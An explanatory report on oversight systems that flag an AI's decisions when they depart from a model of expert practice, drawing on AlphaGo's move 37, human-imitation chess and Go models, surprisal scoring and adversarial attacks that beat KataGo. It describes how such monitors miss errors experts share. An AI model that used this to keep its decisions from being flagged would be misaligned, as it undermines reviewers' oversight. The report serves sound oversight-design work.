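# Flagging when an AI departs from what a human expert would have done

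## What counts as a departure from expert practice

People who oversee an AI system can rarely check every decision it makes. They can choose which ones to check by training a second model to predict what a human expert would have done in the same situation, then flagging for human review any decision that differs from the prediction. This method requires a record of expert decisions to train on, so it suits fields that keep one, such as medicine, air traffic control and board games. It also assumes that decisions experts would find strange are more likely to be wrong, which is only partly true.

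The best-known case of an AI doing something experts found strange comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, and won four. Move 37 of the second game was a "shoulder hit", a familiar kind of move, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth line, farther from the edge of the board than players normally do. After the match Google put the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000. It gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only one he won. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page repeats both figures, but Google didn't show how it calculated them, saying only that they were "based on our data".

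The likely source is a part of AlphaGo trained only to predict human moves. Silver, Huang and colleagues describe it in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* as it stood in October 2015, when the program beat the European champion Fan Hui. They trained a 13-layer neural network to give as much probability as possible to the move the human had made, using 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on KGS, an online Go server, all by players with the high ranks of 6 to 9 dan. On positions kept out of training, the network's first choice matched the human's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from other groups.

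AlphaGo chose its moves by searching through simulated continuations. At each step it followed the move with the highest score, which was the average result of earlier simulations through that move plus a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N). P is the probability from the human-move network, and N is the number of times the search has already tried the move. A move with a P of 1 in 10,000 starts with almost no bonus, so the search tries it late or never. But the bonuses of likelier moves shrink with every visit, and once the search has tried the rare move, good results can keep bringing it back. AlphaGo then played the move with the most visits. The program therefore had both a prediction of the human move and its own estimate of the best move, and at move 37 the two differed.

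A *policy* is a rule, learned or written, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Silver and colleagues write it as p(a|s), where a is the action and s is the situation. An *expert model* predicts what a human expert would do in a given situation. A *departure* is an AI decision that the expert model rates as unlikely, or as far from what experts do. Surprisal, covered later, is the usual measure of how unlikely a decision is. A *flag* is a notice to a reviewer that a particular decision is a departure. The *reviewer* oversees the AI's decisions and can accept, change or stop them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that this person is typically either an expert in the field or someone trained to spot AI failures. AlphaGo had an expert model and made departures, but it lacked the flags and reviewer that a flagging system also needs.

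Most expert models come from imitation learning. A developer collects demonstrations, each pairing a situation with the action an expert took in it, and fits a policy that makes those actions as probable as possible. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, notes that the learner is not generally meant to outperform its expert. This is a limitation for a system that has to do the work itself, but it suits an expert model, because a model that corrected the experts' mistakes would no longer predict them. By contrast, Silver and colleagues trained a second network to win rather than to predict human moves. It began as an exact copy of the human-move network and then learned from games against earlier versions of itself. It beat the original in more than 80% of games, but nothing in this training kept it close to human play.

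*Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026), a review of how researchers construct and use experts, warns that human demonstrations may be inconsistent or biased, and that large, reliable sets of them are hard to get. An expert model trained on these demonstrations also learns any inconsistency or bias in them.

Whether a move counts as a departure also depends on which experts it is compared with, and when they played. In a LessWrong discussion, *what was so great about move 37*, the main developer of KataGo, a later and stronger Go program, reports that a recent KataGo network gives move 37 a probability of about 25% before any search. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), a review of the game with KataGo, found that the program would have played one other exchange first and then the same move. KataGo learned by playing itself, so the 25% is not an estimate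 of human play. But the developer adds that professionals' opening patterns have changed a lot since strong programs arrived. A model fitted to today's games might well give a different figure from the one in 2016, which came from a model of an earlier generation of players.

### The four cases

A decision can be usual or unusual according to the expert model, and either kind can be right or wrong. Here, a decision is right if no available alternative was clearly better, given what one could know at the time.

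| Case | Example from Go | Effect of the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Usual and right | A standard opening move that is also a good one | No flag, and no need for one |
| Usual and wrong | An opening that professionals favoured and stronger programs judge to be bad | No flag, so the error passes |
| Unusual and right | AlphaGo's move 37 | A flag that costs the reviewer attention and may lead to a wrong correction |
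| Unusual and wrong | KataGo failing to rescue a group of stones that a human would have saved | A flag that gives the reviewer a chance to catch the error |

A flag catches something only in the last case. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website of a research team that trained programs to beat KataGo, has a clear example. Kellin Pelrine, an expert-level player on the team, analysed a game in which the attacking program spent more than 100 moves surrounding a group of KataGo's stones that formed a closed loop. KataGo could have saved the group, and with it the game, until move 189, but it did not find the moves needed. Pelrine judged those moves trivial for any human of KataGo's usual strength, and perhaps within reach of someone who had played for a few months. The analysis includes no score from a model of human play, so calling this a departure rests on Pelrine's judgement, though a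 decent model would very likely also predict that an expert would find those moves. The weakness persisted after KataGo's developer added such positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found, in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, that a new attacker still won 56% of games against the version of May 2024, even when KataGo searched very deeply.

Move 37 would have produced the same kind of flag. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026), who runs the company that made AlphaGo, recalls that professional commentators at first took the move for a mistake, and argues that it proved decisive about a hundred moves later. One participant in the LessWrong discussion describes Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional who was commentating live, putting the stone on the demonstration board and then moving it elsewhere, as if someone had relayed the move wrongly. KataGo's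 developer rates the move less highly than Hassabis does, because modern programs' evaluation of the position hardly changes across it and other moves were about as good. The engine evidence is the better guide to how much the move mattered. The move was sound on either account, but a reviewer who reacted as Redmond first did and had the power to overrule it would have replaced it.

The errors that experts share are harder to see, because nothing draws attention to them. AlphaGo Master, a later version of AlphaGo, won 60 games against human players without a loss. According to KataGo's developer, modern programs rate the human's position as very bad by the end of the opening in many of those games. An AI that had learned its openings from such players would have made the same choices, and an expert model fitted to the same records would have rated those choices as normal. It took a stronger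 player from outside the tradition to expose the errors. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) quotes a professional commentator who said, even during the Seoul match, that people had started to rethink moves they used to regard as bad.

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions, of which 55 are errors. Fifteen of the errors are unusual, and so are 45 of the good decisions. If every unusual decision is flagged, the reviewer receives 60 flags, 15 of them for errors. The *flag precision* (the share of flagged decisions that are errors) is therefore 25%. The other 40 errors never reach the reviewer. A better AI does not necessarily make the flags more useful. If it makes fewer unusual errors and more good decisions that experts would overlook, precision falls.

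Unusual decisions are also more common in total than their individual probabilities suggest. Silver and colleagues estimate that a Go position has about 250 legal moves and that a game lasts about 150 moves. If 200 of those legal moves each had a probability of 1 in 20,000, a human would play one of them 1% of the time, or once or twice a game. Human experts also depart from the expert model, as Lee did with move 78.

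That move also shows why a decision shouldn't be judged by its result. It won the game, and commentators called it brilliant. Garlock (2016) reported in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* that Redmond had gone over the position by the next day and was convinced that the move did not work, although it had somehow provoked a fatal mistake from AlphaGo. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) reached a similar verdict using KataGo, which would have kept a comfortable lead in AlphaGo's place. By the definition above, Lee's move was probably unusual and wrong, and it won because AlphaGo answered it badly.

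AlphaGo's reply, move 79, is harder to classify. Business Insider's *Humanity's best Go player finally beat Google's DeepMind computer* describes it as unusual and reports that Hassabis called it a genuine mistake. Neither that article nor Hassabis's own match log gives the probability that a human would have played it, so we can't tell whether it would have been flagged. Stronger Go programs can settle years later whether such a move was a mistake, but medicine has no equivalent for checking a system like the AI Clinician, which recommended treatments for sepsis.

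### What a departure is not

Low confidence is a different signal from a departure, because an AI's confidence is its own estimate of how well it is doing and does not measure whether an expert would have done the same thing. In another game on the *Adversarial policies in Go* site, KataGo's estimated chance of winning fell from 91% on move 248 to less than 1% on its next turn. A warning tied to low confidence would have stayed off until the position was already collapsing. An AI can also have low confidence without departing from expert practice. If it cannot decide between two treatments that doctors prescribe every day, neither choice is a departure.

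A departure from expert practice does not have to break a rule. AlphaGo's human-move network assigned probabilities only to legal moves, and move 37 was legal. Conversely, if most experienced drivers slightly exceed the speed limit on an empty road, a self-driving car that does the same breaks the law but matches expert practice. Checking for broken rules requires someone to have written the rules down, whereas a model of expert behavior can learn conventions that nobody has stated, though it will also learn customary violations.

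A third standard is whether an action surprises a particular user. KataGo's developer notes that a top professional may find moves that most strong amateurs would not consider. Such a move from an AI would startle an amateur, but a model of professional play might rate it as ordinary. A system that warned each user about actions they didn't expect would need a model of that user, and if the user were a novice, it would flag much of what experts do routinely.

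### Who decides, and whose decision the alert concerns

What a flag can achieve depends on whether the AI advises or acts. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, illustrates the advisory case with air traffic controllers. They watch for AI recommendations that deviate from typical pilot decisions, among other things, and can accept, override or modify any recommendation. The controllers rely on their own knowledge of what an expert would do, and a flag would give them a second opinion before anyone acts on the recommendation.

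When the AI acts on its own, timing matters much more, because a flag raised after an irreversible step can prevent only the next one. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tests this kind of oversight in a simulated back office. Before each irreversible action, a supervisor must either let the agent proceed or replace the action with another, and it may intervene only once per run. The supervisor is penalized for intervening on an agent that would have succeeded and for letting a mistake through. These two penalties match the two unusual cases in the table, but the evidence is only related, because the supervisor is also an AI and has no expert model to consult.

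*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common classification of human oversight. A person *in the loop* approves each decision, a person *on the loop* monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a person *over the loop* sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Flags mostly serve the person on the loop, who needs a way to decide what counts as an exception. The paper also observes that the field designed these oversight models for a classifier whose output goes to a human, that is, for AI that advises.

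An AI agent can also flag its own likely departures from expert practice. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) describes an agent that asks a human to take over when its action is likely to deviate from the expert's. After 5,000 training steps, its results nearly matched those of a method in which a human watched continuously. This evidence is closely related but indirect, because the human takes over to teach the agent rather than to review its work.

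In much of the other evidence, software checks a human's decisions. A hospital system, for example, can compare a doctor's order with what doctors usually order for similar patients and alert the doctor if it is unusual. The same calculation may be used to flag an AI's decisions, but the findings do not necessarily apply there. The model is built from records of doctors' orders, so a doctor's very unusual order has a fair chance of being a slip, whereas an AI may differ from doctors systematically, for better or worse. The doctor who gets the alert also usually knows why the order was unusual and can dismiss the alert or correct the order in seconds, while someone reviewing an AI's decision has to infer the reason. This report therefore treats findings about alerts on human decisions as related evidence about flags on AI decisions.

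To build a flagging system, a designer first needs a model of what an expert would do, then a measure of how far a decision or a whole plan departs from it, and a way to handle situations that no expert has met. The designer then chooses which departures to flag and how to explain them, and the reviewer judges whether each one is an error or an improvement. A trial with reviewers is the only way to find out whether the flags help.

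## Building a model of what the expert would do

A developer can train a model of an expert on records of what experts did, write one from guidelines on what experts should do, construct an imaginary expert with fixed abilities, or ask a general language model to act as the expert. Training on records gives the most detailed predictions. Chess and Go have enormous collections of such records, so most of the measured results come from those two games. These results are only indirect evidence, because researchers built the models as sparring partners, teaching aids and cheat detectors, and did not test them as a check on an AI's decisions.

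### Records of human decisions

A program that plays well is a poor model of how people play. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) measured how often chess programs chose the move a human had played on Lichess, an online chess site. Stockfish, the leading engine, matched 33 to 41% of moves. Chess sites weaken Stockfish for human opponents by limiting how far ahead it searches, but the strongest versions were the best at predicting even weak players' moves. Leela, which learned by playing itself, matched 46% at most. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar figure for Go, where strong amateurs had played the preferred move of the program KataGo in 39.5% of middle-game positions. A system that flagged every disagreement with a strong engine would therefore flag most of good human players' moves.

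McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's model, Maia, has the same kind of neural network as Leela but learned from human games. They trained nine networks, one for each 100-point band of player ratings from 1100 to 1900 (the Lichess average was 1525), on 12 million games each. Each network takes the current board and the last 12 moves and predicts the move it rates most likely. Unlike AlphaGo, it does not search ahead. Adding search lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

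They tested each network on about 500,000 positions per rating band. They left out the first ten moves of each game, which players often know by heart, and any move made with under 30 seconds on the clock. Accuracy ranged from 46%, when the 1900 network predicted players rated 1100, to just over 52%. Each network did best on players rated close to the ones it had learned from.

Because the nine networks learned independently, their predictions could vary erratically from one rating to the next. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with one network that takes both players' ratings as inputs. Its prediction accuracy averaged 53.25% on the paper's test, compared with 51.39% for the best single Maia network. The probability it gave to the correct move rose steadily with rating in 27% of sampled positions, compared with 1% for the original Maia. With the separate networks,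 changing the reference player's rating from 1400 to 1500 might make flags appear and vanish for reasons unrelated to chess.

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, treated a game as a kind of text. Their model, Allie, started from the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, and learned from 91 million games to predict the next move, the time a human would spend on it, and when a player would resign. Doubling the model's size barely improved its predictions of moves; the limit was the number of human games available. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, then did better with a much smaller model, Maia-3, whose design follows the geometry of the board. They compared it with the earlier models on Allie's test set of 884,049 positions:

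| Model | Parameters | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia (the network nearest the player's rating) | 92 million | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Allie | 355 million | 55.7% (55.9% with search) |
| Maia-3 | 79 million | 57.1% |

The most accurate general predictor of late 2026 adds the players' remaining time and recent pace to the Maia-3 design (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026, *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*). On games from May 2026, it matched 57.88% of moves under Maia-3's test rules, compared with 57.46% for Maia-3. With fast games and time scrambles included, it matched 56.79%, compared with 55.45% for Maia-3.

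Search does help predict the moves of the very best players. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) takes Maia-3's 16 likeliest moves, has Stockfish evaluate each one, and adjusts their probabilities with a small extra network. Together with a short numerical profile of each player, this raised accuracy from 61.1% to 68.4% for players rated above 3000. The result is compatible with the finding that search hurt Maia, because Maia's search pushed predictions towards better moves for players who often miss them. Matilda instead learned from game records how often strong players find the engine's top-rated move. When Carlson repeated the experiment in Go, search improved predictions for professionals but made almost no difference for amateurs.

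The Go experiment used KataGo's human-imitation network, which was released in July 2024 and is separate from the network KataGo plays with. *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (2025) describes its input as the position, both players' ranks and the date of the game, and its output as a probability for every legal move. A user can set the rank anywhere from 20 kyu, a beginner, to 9 dan, or choose a professional from any year between 1800 and 2023. Hsueh and Ikeda (2024), in *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves*, found that the network matched 40.0% of moves by 16-kyu amateurs and 56.3% of moves by 9-dan amateurs. It matched 55.5% of moves in professional games from 2012 and 56.6% in those from 2022. AlphaGo's human-move network had scored 57.0% nine years earlier, though on a different set of games.

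Getting enough data is harder than getting enough computing power. Dziwniel and Lu trained each of their models on a single consumer graphics card, but their training set held 1.8 billion positions. No hospital department has anything close to that many records of one kind of decision. AlphaGo's network was trained on only 160,000 games, but that is still a lot of records for most professions.

Someone also has to check who made the recorded decisions. Carlson found that between 76% and 98% of the raw records for players rated above 3000 came from computer accounts or from accounts that Lichess had marked for breaking its rules, mostly by cheating. Other fields may soon have the same problem. Once doctors or controllers routinely accept an AI's recommendations, their records will partly reflect the AI's decisions, and a model trained on those records would be less likely to flag the AI when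 it departs from what a human expert would have done.

### Why a good model misses about half of single moves

Much of the apparent error in a model's predictions comes from experts disagreeing with each other. If five of ten experts choose A in the same position, three choose B and two choose C, the best single prediction is A, and it is right half the time. The same person may also choose differently when facing the same position again, which is partly why *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) puts the maximum accuracy for predicting amateur players far below 100%.

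The amount of disagreement depends on the position. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that every model was more accurate when the gap between the best and second-best move was wider, because a position with one good move often has an obvious one, such as recapturing a piece. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) reports that its models became less certain as games moved from the opening into the middle game, probably because players had more reasonable options.

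When a model's first choice differs from the move a player made, that move is usually among the model's next few choices. In Carlson's test of about 1.56 million decisions by players rated above 2500, the move played was Maia-3's first choice 62% of the time and its second choice 18% of the time. It was among the first five 95% of the time and outside the first 16 in 0.16% of cases. Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, reports a similar pattern for ordinary players in slower games, where 55.23% of moves matched the model's first choice and 90.95% were among its first five.

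These figures rule out the simplest rule, which is to flag the AI whenever its choice differs from the model's top prediction. That rule would flag 38% of the strong players' own moves in Carlson's test. Flagging only moves outside the top five would reduce this to about 5%. But a fixed cut-off of five is also crude, because the fifth choice may be normal in one position and absurd in another. The expert model therefore has to give a probability for each option.

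Disagreement doesn't explain all the misses, however. The gains from the clock and from search show that the older models missed some predictable human moves because they lacked information or ability. Nobody knows how high accuracy can go. On Allie's test set it has risen by only 5.5 points from Maia to Maia-3, which suggests that the limit for ordinary players may not be far above 60%, but Matilda's 68.4% shows that the limit is higher for some groups.

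### Checking the probabilities

An expert model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often experts choose the options. To check this, a developer takes expert decisions that the model did not train on and groups the available options by predicted probability. Experts should have chosen about one in five of the options given a probability near 20%, and about one in a hundred of those near 1%. A quick check uses only the model's top-ranked option for each decision. If those options have an average probability of 80% but match the expert's choice only 57% of the time, the model is overconfident.

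Accuracy cannot reveal this. Hsueh and Ikeda give the example of a position in which eight of ten players choose one move and two choose another. Model A predicts 80% and 20%, and model B predicts 60% and 40%. Both have the right favourite, so both score 80% for accuracy, although only A has the proportions right. To separate them, the researchers use the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the moves people actually played:

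(P(a₁|s₁) × P(a₂|s₂) × … × P(a_N|s_N))^(1/N)

Here aᵢ is the move played in position sᵢ, and N is the number of positions. Model A scores about 0.61 and model B about 0.55. The measure heavily penalizes a model for treating a real human move as nearly impossible. If one of ten moves gets a probability of 0.0001 when it should have had 0.1, the score halves. This penalty is useful here because each such mistake could cause a false flag. A more lenient alternative, which *UniMaia* (2026) calls expected accuracy, averages the probabilities given to the human moves, so a near-zero probability lowers the score only slightly more than a low one.

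A stricter standard requires the model to be right about each case, not only on average. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), an introduction to the subject, calls this human-uncertainty calibration, which means that for a given case, the model's probability for each option should equal the share of people who choose it. It describes separate measures for whether the model is as uncertain as people are, whether it ranks the options in the same order, and whether the probabilities agree. Applying the standard requires many people to judge the same case. In chess, hundreds of players have reached some of the same positions, but a hospital would have to show one patient's record to a panel of doctors.

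Errors can also cancel out in an average. Dziwniel and Lu drew moves at random according to their models' probabilities and used Stockfish to measure how bad they were. A version without access to the clock played too weakly when the human had plenty of time and too strongly when time was running out. In positions where players had less than 5% of their time left, humans blundered on 11.6% of moves, compared with 11.4% for the version with the clock and 9.5% for the version without it. A hospital could similarly check calibration separately for night shifts, emergencies and rare conditions.

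Hsueh and Ikeda found a different bias in KataGo's human network. People tend to reply close to the opponent's last move, and weaker players do so more, but the network's moves were on average too far away. In one game between 1-kyu players, White answered next to Black's last stone. The network gave that reply a probability of 7.7% and a move elsewhere that pushed through Black's line 72.0%. Increasing the weight on nearby moves raised the reply's probability to 41.3%. The same correction raised accuracy from 40.0% to 46.8% for 16-kyu players and from 56.3% to 57.8% for 9-dan players. Without it, a flagging system would have treated some ordinary local replies as more unusual than they were.

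Small probabilities are the hardest to check, and flags depend on them most. Suppose a department has 10,000 past decisions with 20 options each, and the model gave half of those 200,000 options a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the model is right, doctors should have chosen about ten of them. But the count could easily be six or fourteen by chance, so the department could only roughly confirm that such options are this rare. It could learn almost nothing about options with a predicted probability of one in a million. Google's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for move 37 would need the same kind of check.

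### Whose practice to model

"What an expert would do" depends on the expert. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg compared Maia networks trained on different ratings and found that any two of them predicted the same move in only 65 to 79% of positions. KataGo's release notes, *New Human-like Play and Analysis*, show how predictions for a single Go position vary with the rank the network is set to. At 20 kyu, it predicts that Black will follow White's last move. At 1 dan, it predicts one of several moves that attack the shape of White's stones. At 9 dan, its top prediction is a strike at one precise weak point, which analysis confirms is among the best moves. An AI that played the strike would match a model of top amateurs but probably depart from a model of beginners.

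Whether a recommendation is flagged can depend on which experts the system models. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that an AI recommends drug B for a patient, and the system flags any recommendation that the modeled experts would have less than a 5% chance of making. Nationwide, 3% of specialists would prescribe B in such a case, compared with 30% at the leading research hospitals and 10% at the local hospital, where the figure is higher than the national one because the hospital took part in the drug's trial. The doctor reviewing the decision has never prescribed B. The system would flag the recommendation if it modeled specialists nationwide or the reviewing doctor, but not if it modeled specialists at the leading research hospitals or the local hospital.

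**Average practice** is the standard with the most records, and the most common choice in a group can be better than a typical member's choices. Hsueh and Ikeda set KataGo's human network to 3 kyu and had it play against a program of about that rank. It won 97.5% of games when it always played its most likely move, but 38.5% when it picked moves at random according to its probabilities. They explain the first result as a majority vote, in which if six players in ten find the winning move and four play a losing one, the most likely move always wins. Ordinary practitioners can therefore provide a fairly high standard, except where most of them make the same mistake.

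The best experts' practice is the natural standard for catching errors, but these experts leave few records, so a model can offer a "best expert" setting without having learned what they do. Carlson's test included only 105 verified humans rated above 3000. The chess model Maia-3 accepts ratings that high, but its training put all players above 2600 into one group no larger than any other 100-point band. In one test position, raising the players' ratings to 3200 cut the probability of the top move from 0.65 to 0.27. Carlson argues that the training data can't support this change.

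A model of local practice suits a reviewer who does not want flags on things that everyone in the building does. But it has fewer records to learn from, and it also learns the building's bad habits. Even the chess models are local. Dziwniel and Lu warn that theirs describe play on Lichess, and that people may play differently on other sites or over a physical board.

A model of the individual reviewer would predict which decisions that person is likely to find odd. So far, personal models have added little for the effort. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), further training of Maia-2 on individual players improved average accuracy by 0.5%. Carlson cites earlier work that gained 4 to 5 points per player but needed at least 5,000 games from each player. Carlson's own compact player profiles begin to help after about 60 moves, or two games, though the gain is small.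 A worse drawback for oversight is that a personal model would not flag an AI for making the reviewer's own habitual mistakes.

The strongest group with enough reliable records is usually the better choice for finding errors. With a network like KataGo's, a reviewer can also compare several groups. A move that is common at 10 kyu and rare at 9 dan looks like a weak player's mistake, while a move that is rare at every rank could be a blunder or something new. A reviewer should probably treat these two cases differently, but can't distinguish them using one group's probability alone.

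### Experts built without decision records

Written guidelines are an obvious starting point where records are scarce. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (Skidanov, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) turns textbook advice on openings into short programs that track, for example, whether a player is controlling the centre, castling early or moving the queen too soon. It then trains simple statistical models on 5,000 games to learn how players follow that advice, and reports 80 to 84% accuracy, against 47 to 53% for a version of Maia retrained on openings.

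The comparison is misleading. Their model classified one move at a time as one a human would or would not play, on data balanced so that half the examples were real moves. Guessing would score 50%. Picking the right move from all the legal ones is much harder. When they used their model to estimate the probability of each move, which flagging requires, it could not match Maia. The guideline approach needed far fewer games, and its inputs are ideas that a player would recognise, so it may be easier to explain to a reviewer. But it needed a specialist to write the rules, and guidelines describe what people should do, which often differs from what they do.

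Records of average drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and driving regulators don't want to hold automated cars to that standard. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for cars that keep their own lane on motorways, therefore refers to a "competent and careful human driver". Its guidance specifies how quickly this imaginary driver reacts and brakes. When another car cuts in, the driver needs 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then takes 0.6 seconds to reach a deceleration of 0.774 g. At 60 km/h, the highest speed that the original rules allowed, the car travels about 19 metres before the brakes begin to act. If this driver would have avoided the collision, the automated car should avoid it too. Amendments in 2022 extended the regulation to lane changes and to speeds of up to 130 km/h.

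Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, built a reference driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". NIEON is never drunk, drowsy or distracted, and its reaction timing is fitted to human responses in real traffic conflicts. In 2022 Waymo reported simulations of real fatal crashes in which the tested driver had to respond to someone else's mistake. NIEON avoided 62.5% of the collisions, and Waymo's own system avoided 75%.

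A reference driver makes the choice of standard explicit, and anyone can recalculate the result, but it covers very little. The driver in Regulation No. 157's guidance only brakes, and the guidance applies it to a few situations, such as a car cutting in or slowing down ahead. It gives a threshold instead of the probabilities an expert model would give, so it can show that a car braked later than a careful person would have, but not how unusual that was. It also doesn't cover ordinary choices for which no one has written down the right answer, such as when to let another driver merge. Both driving examples are indirect evidence about flagging, because the regulator and Waymo use the reference driver to assess a whole system, not to send flags to a reviewer.

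The easiest way to model the expert is to ask a general language model to act as one. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the moves of each game in standard chess notation and had it continue. It matched 53.7% of human moves without special training for the task, better than Maia but worse than Allie. Chess was an unusually easy case because the internet is full of games in that notation. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, so its score is weak evidence of how well current models would do.

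A more capable language model will not necessarily be better at predicting what an expert would do. The chess engine Stockfish, for example, is better at playing chess than at predicting human moves. Similarly, a language model asked to predict a doctor's decision may instead give its own best answer. If the AI under review and the expert model come from the same company or learned from similar text, they may also make the same unusual mistake, which would then go unflagged. A developer can test for both problems only by comparing the model's predictions with some real expert decisions, so using a language model reduces the need for expert records but doesn't remove it.

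### Copied errors, old habits and missing information

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that Maia was better than Leela at predicting human moves of almost every quality, including large blunders. This is useful in a chess tutor, but a flagging system that predicts an expert's errors won't flag an AI that makes the same ones.

Changing the clock reading given to the model is a partial remedy. Dziwniel and Lu took positions in which players were short of time and gave their model false clock readings that showed plenty. Its blunder rate on those positions fell from 11.4% to 9.0%. A hospital whose records include the doctor's workload could do something similar by having its model predict what doctors would do on a quiet day, even when the AI is working on a busy one. This would remove some mistakes made through haste, but not those that experts make even when they have enough time.

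A model built on old records makes the opposite error, flagging decisions that have since become normal. KataGo's human network accounts for the change in Go openings with separate amateur settings for play before and after AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, and it lets the user choose the year for professional play. Setting a date helps only if the records reach it, and the professional settings stop at 2023. When a medical guideline changes overnight, the only records describe the practice that doctors have been told to abandon. Until enough new records accumulate, someone has to write the new rule into the model by hand or switch off the flags it affects.

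Missing information is harder to notice. The board shows nearly everything that should matter to a chess player, yet Kumar S found that adding the last 20 moves to a board-only model raised accuracy by 5.24 points, and adding the time control and clock raised it by another 2.38. Tang and colleagues had left earlier moves out of Maia-2 because they judged that those moves had little effect on human decisions, but Monroe and colleagues later found a substantial gain from including the previous seven positions. Experienced researchers misjudged this in a game where every move is recorded, so developers in other fields should expect to miss more.

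A doctor also notices things that never reach the file, such as how ill a patient looks. Suppose doctors give treatment A to patients who look well and treatment B to those who look ill, and the file records only the treatment. If 70% of patients look well, the model learns that doctors choose A 70% of the time and B 30%. It will then flag neither treatment for any patient, even when an AI gives A to someone who looks very ill. Better training on the same files cannot fix this, because the hospital would have to start recording how ill patients look.

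## Scoring a single decision against the expert model

A designer has to turn the expert model's probabilities into a score for the action the AI chose. In the formulas below, P_E(a|s) is the expert model's probability for action a in situation s, and P_AI(a|s) is the AI's probability for the same action.

### Mismatch and rank

The crudest score only records whether the AI's action differs from the one with the highest P_E. It works even when the expert model produces only one answer, as a written guideline does. But it treats all disagreements alike. If experts choose between two drugs 51% to 49%, an AI that picks the slightly less popular drug gets the same score as one that picks a drug no expert would consider. The score also flags far too many decisions. Even with Maia-3, the chess model from Monroe and colleagues, it would flag about 43% of ordinary human moves.

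A system can be more forgiving by using an action's rank, which is one plus the number of actions that the expert model gives a higher probability. For example, it might flag only actions ranked fourth or lower. Similarly, *Predicting Human Chess Moves* counts a prediction as correct if the human's move was among the model's three most likely moves.

Rank ignores how much more likely one option is than another. Suppose 97% of doctors would give a patient one antibiotic, and 1% would give each of three others. An AI that chose the second-ranked drug would pass a rank-based test, although almost no doctor would have chosen it. If experts are instead spread evenly over 100 options, the order is arbitrary, and the option ranked last is as normal as any other. Rank is still useful when a model orders the options well but its probabilities are unreliable.

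### Surprisal

*Surprisal* uses the probability itself:

surprisal(a|s) = −log₂ P_E(a|s)

The result is in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. An action with a probability of 50% has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1% has 6.6 bits. Move 37, which Google put at 0.01%, has 13.3 bits.

*Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues, 2013) used 1 − P_E(a|s) instead. This puts actions in the same order as surprisal but gives the rarest ones nearly equal scores, so a probability of 1% scores 0.99 and a probability of 0.01% scores 0.9999. The system learned from the records of 2,878 heart-surgery patients, then looked for unusual drug and laboratory orders, including missing ones, in the records of 1,608 later patients. Fifteen physicians reviewed 222 of the resulting alerts, three to each alert, and in 55% of cases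 a majority of the three found the alert useful. That share rose from 25% among the lowest-scoring alerts to 66% among the highest.

The score was still a weak guide to which alerts were useful. Given one useful alert and one useless one, the useful alert had the higher score 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The evidence is also indirect, because doctors rather than an AI made the decisions. The researchers drew all 222 alerts from the most unusual orders of each kind, so we can't tell from the study how many errors were among ordinary-looking orders.

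### Correcting for disagreement among experts

A surprisal of 6.6 bits means different things in the two examples above. When 97% of doctors agree on an antibiotic, choosing a drug with a probability of 1% is a clear departure. But if experts are spread evenly over 100 options, every option has a surprisal of 6.6 bits, so a system that flagged every surprisal above 6 bits would flag any choice, including the one an expert would have made.

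The remedy is to subtract the surprisal that an expert's own choice would have on average. This average is the *entropy* of the expert model in that situation:

H(s) = −Σ P_E(b|s) log₂ P_E(b|s)

The sum runs over every available action b. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) traces both definitions to Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of information. Surprisal minus entropy gives the *excess surprisal*:

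| | Experts mostly agree | Experts scatter |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' choices | 97% for one drug, 1% for each of three others | 1% for each of 100 options |
| Surprisal of a 1% option | 6.6 bits | 6.6 bits |
| Entropy | 0.2 bits | 6.6 bits |
| Excess surprisal | 6.4 bits | 0 bits |

If the expert model is calibrated, experts' own decisions have an average excess of zero. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in human writing in *Locally Typical Sampling*, where the difference between a word's surprisal and the entropy at that point centred near zero. They treated much too predictable words as unnatural too, but only a positive excess matters for flagging a single decision, since a negative one means the AI chose something experts readily choose.

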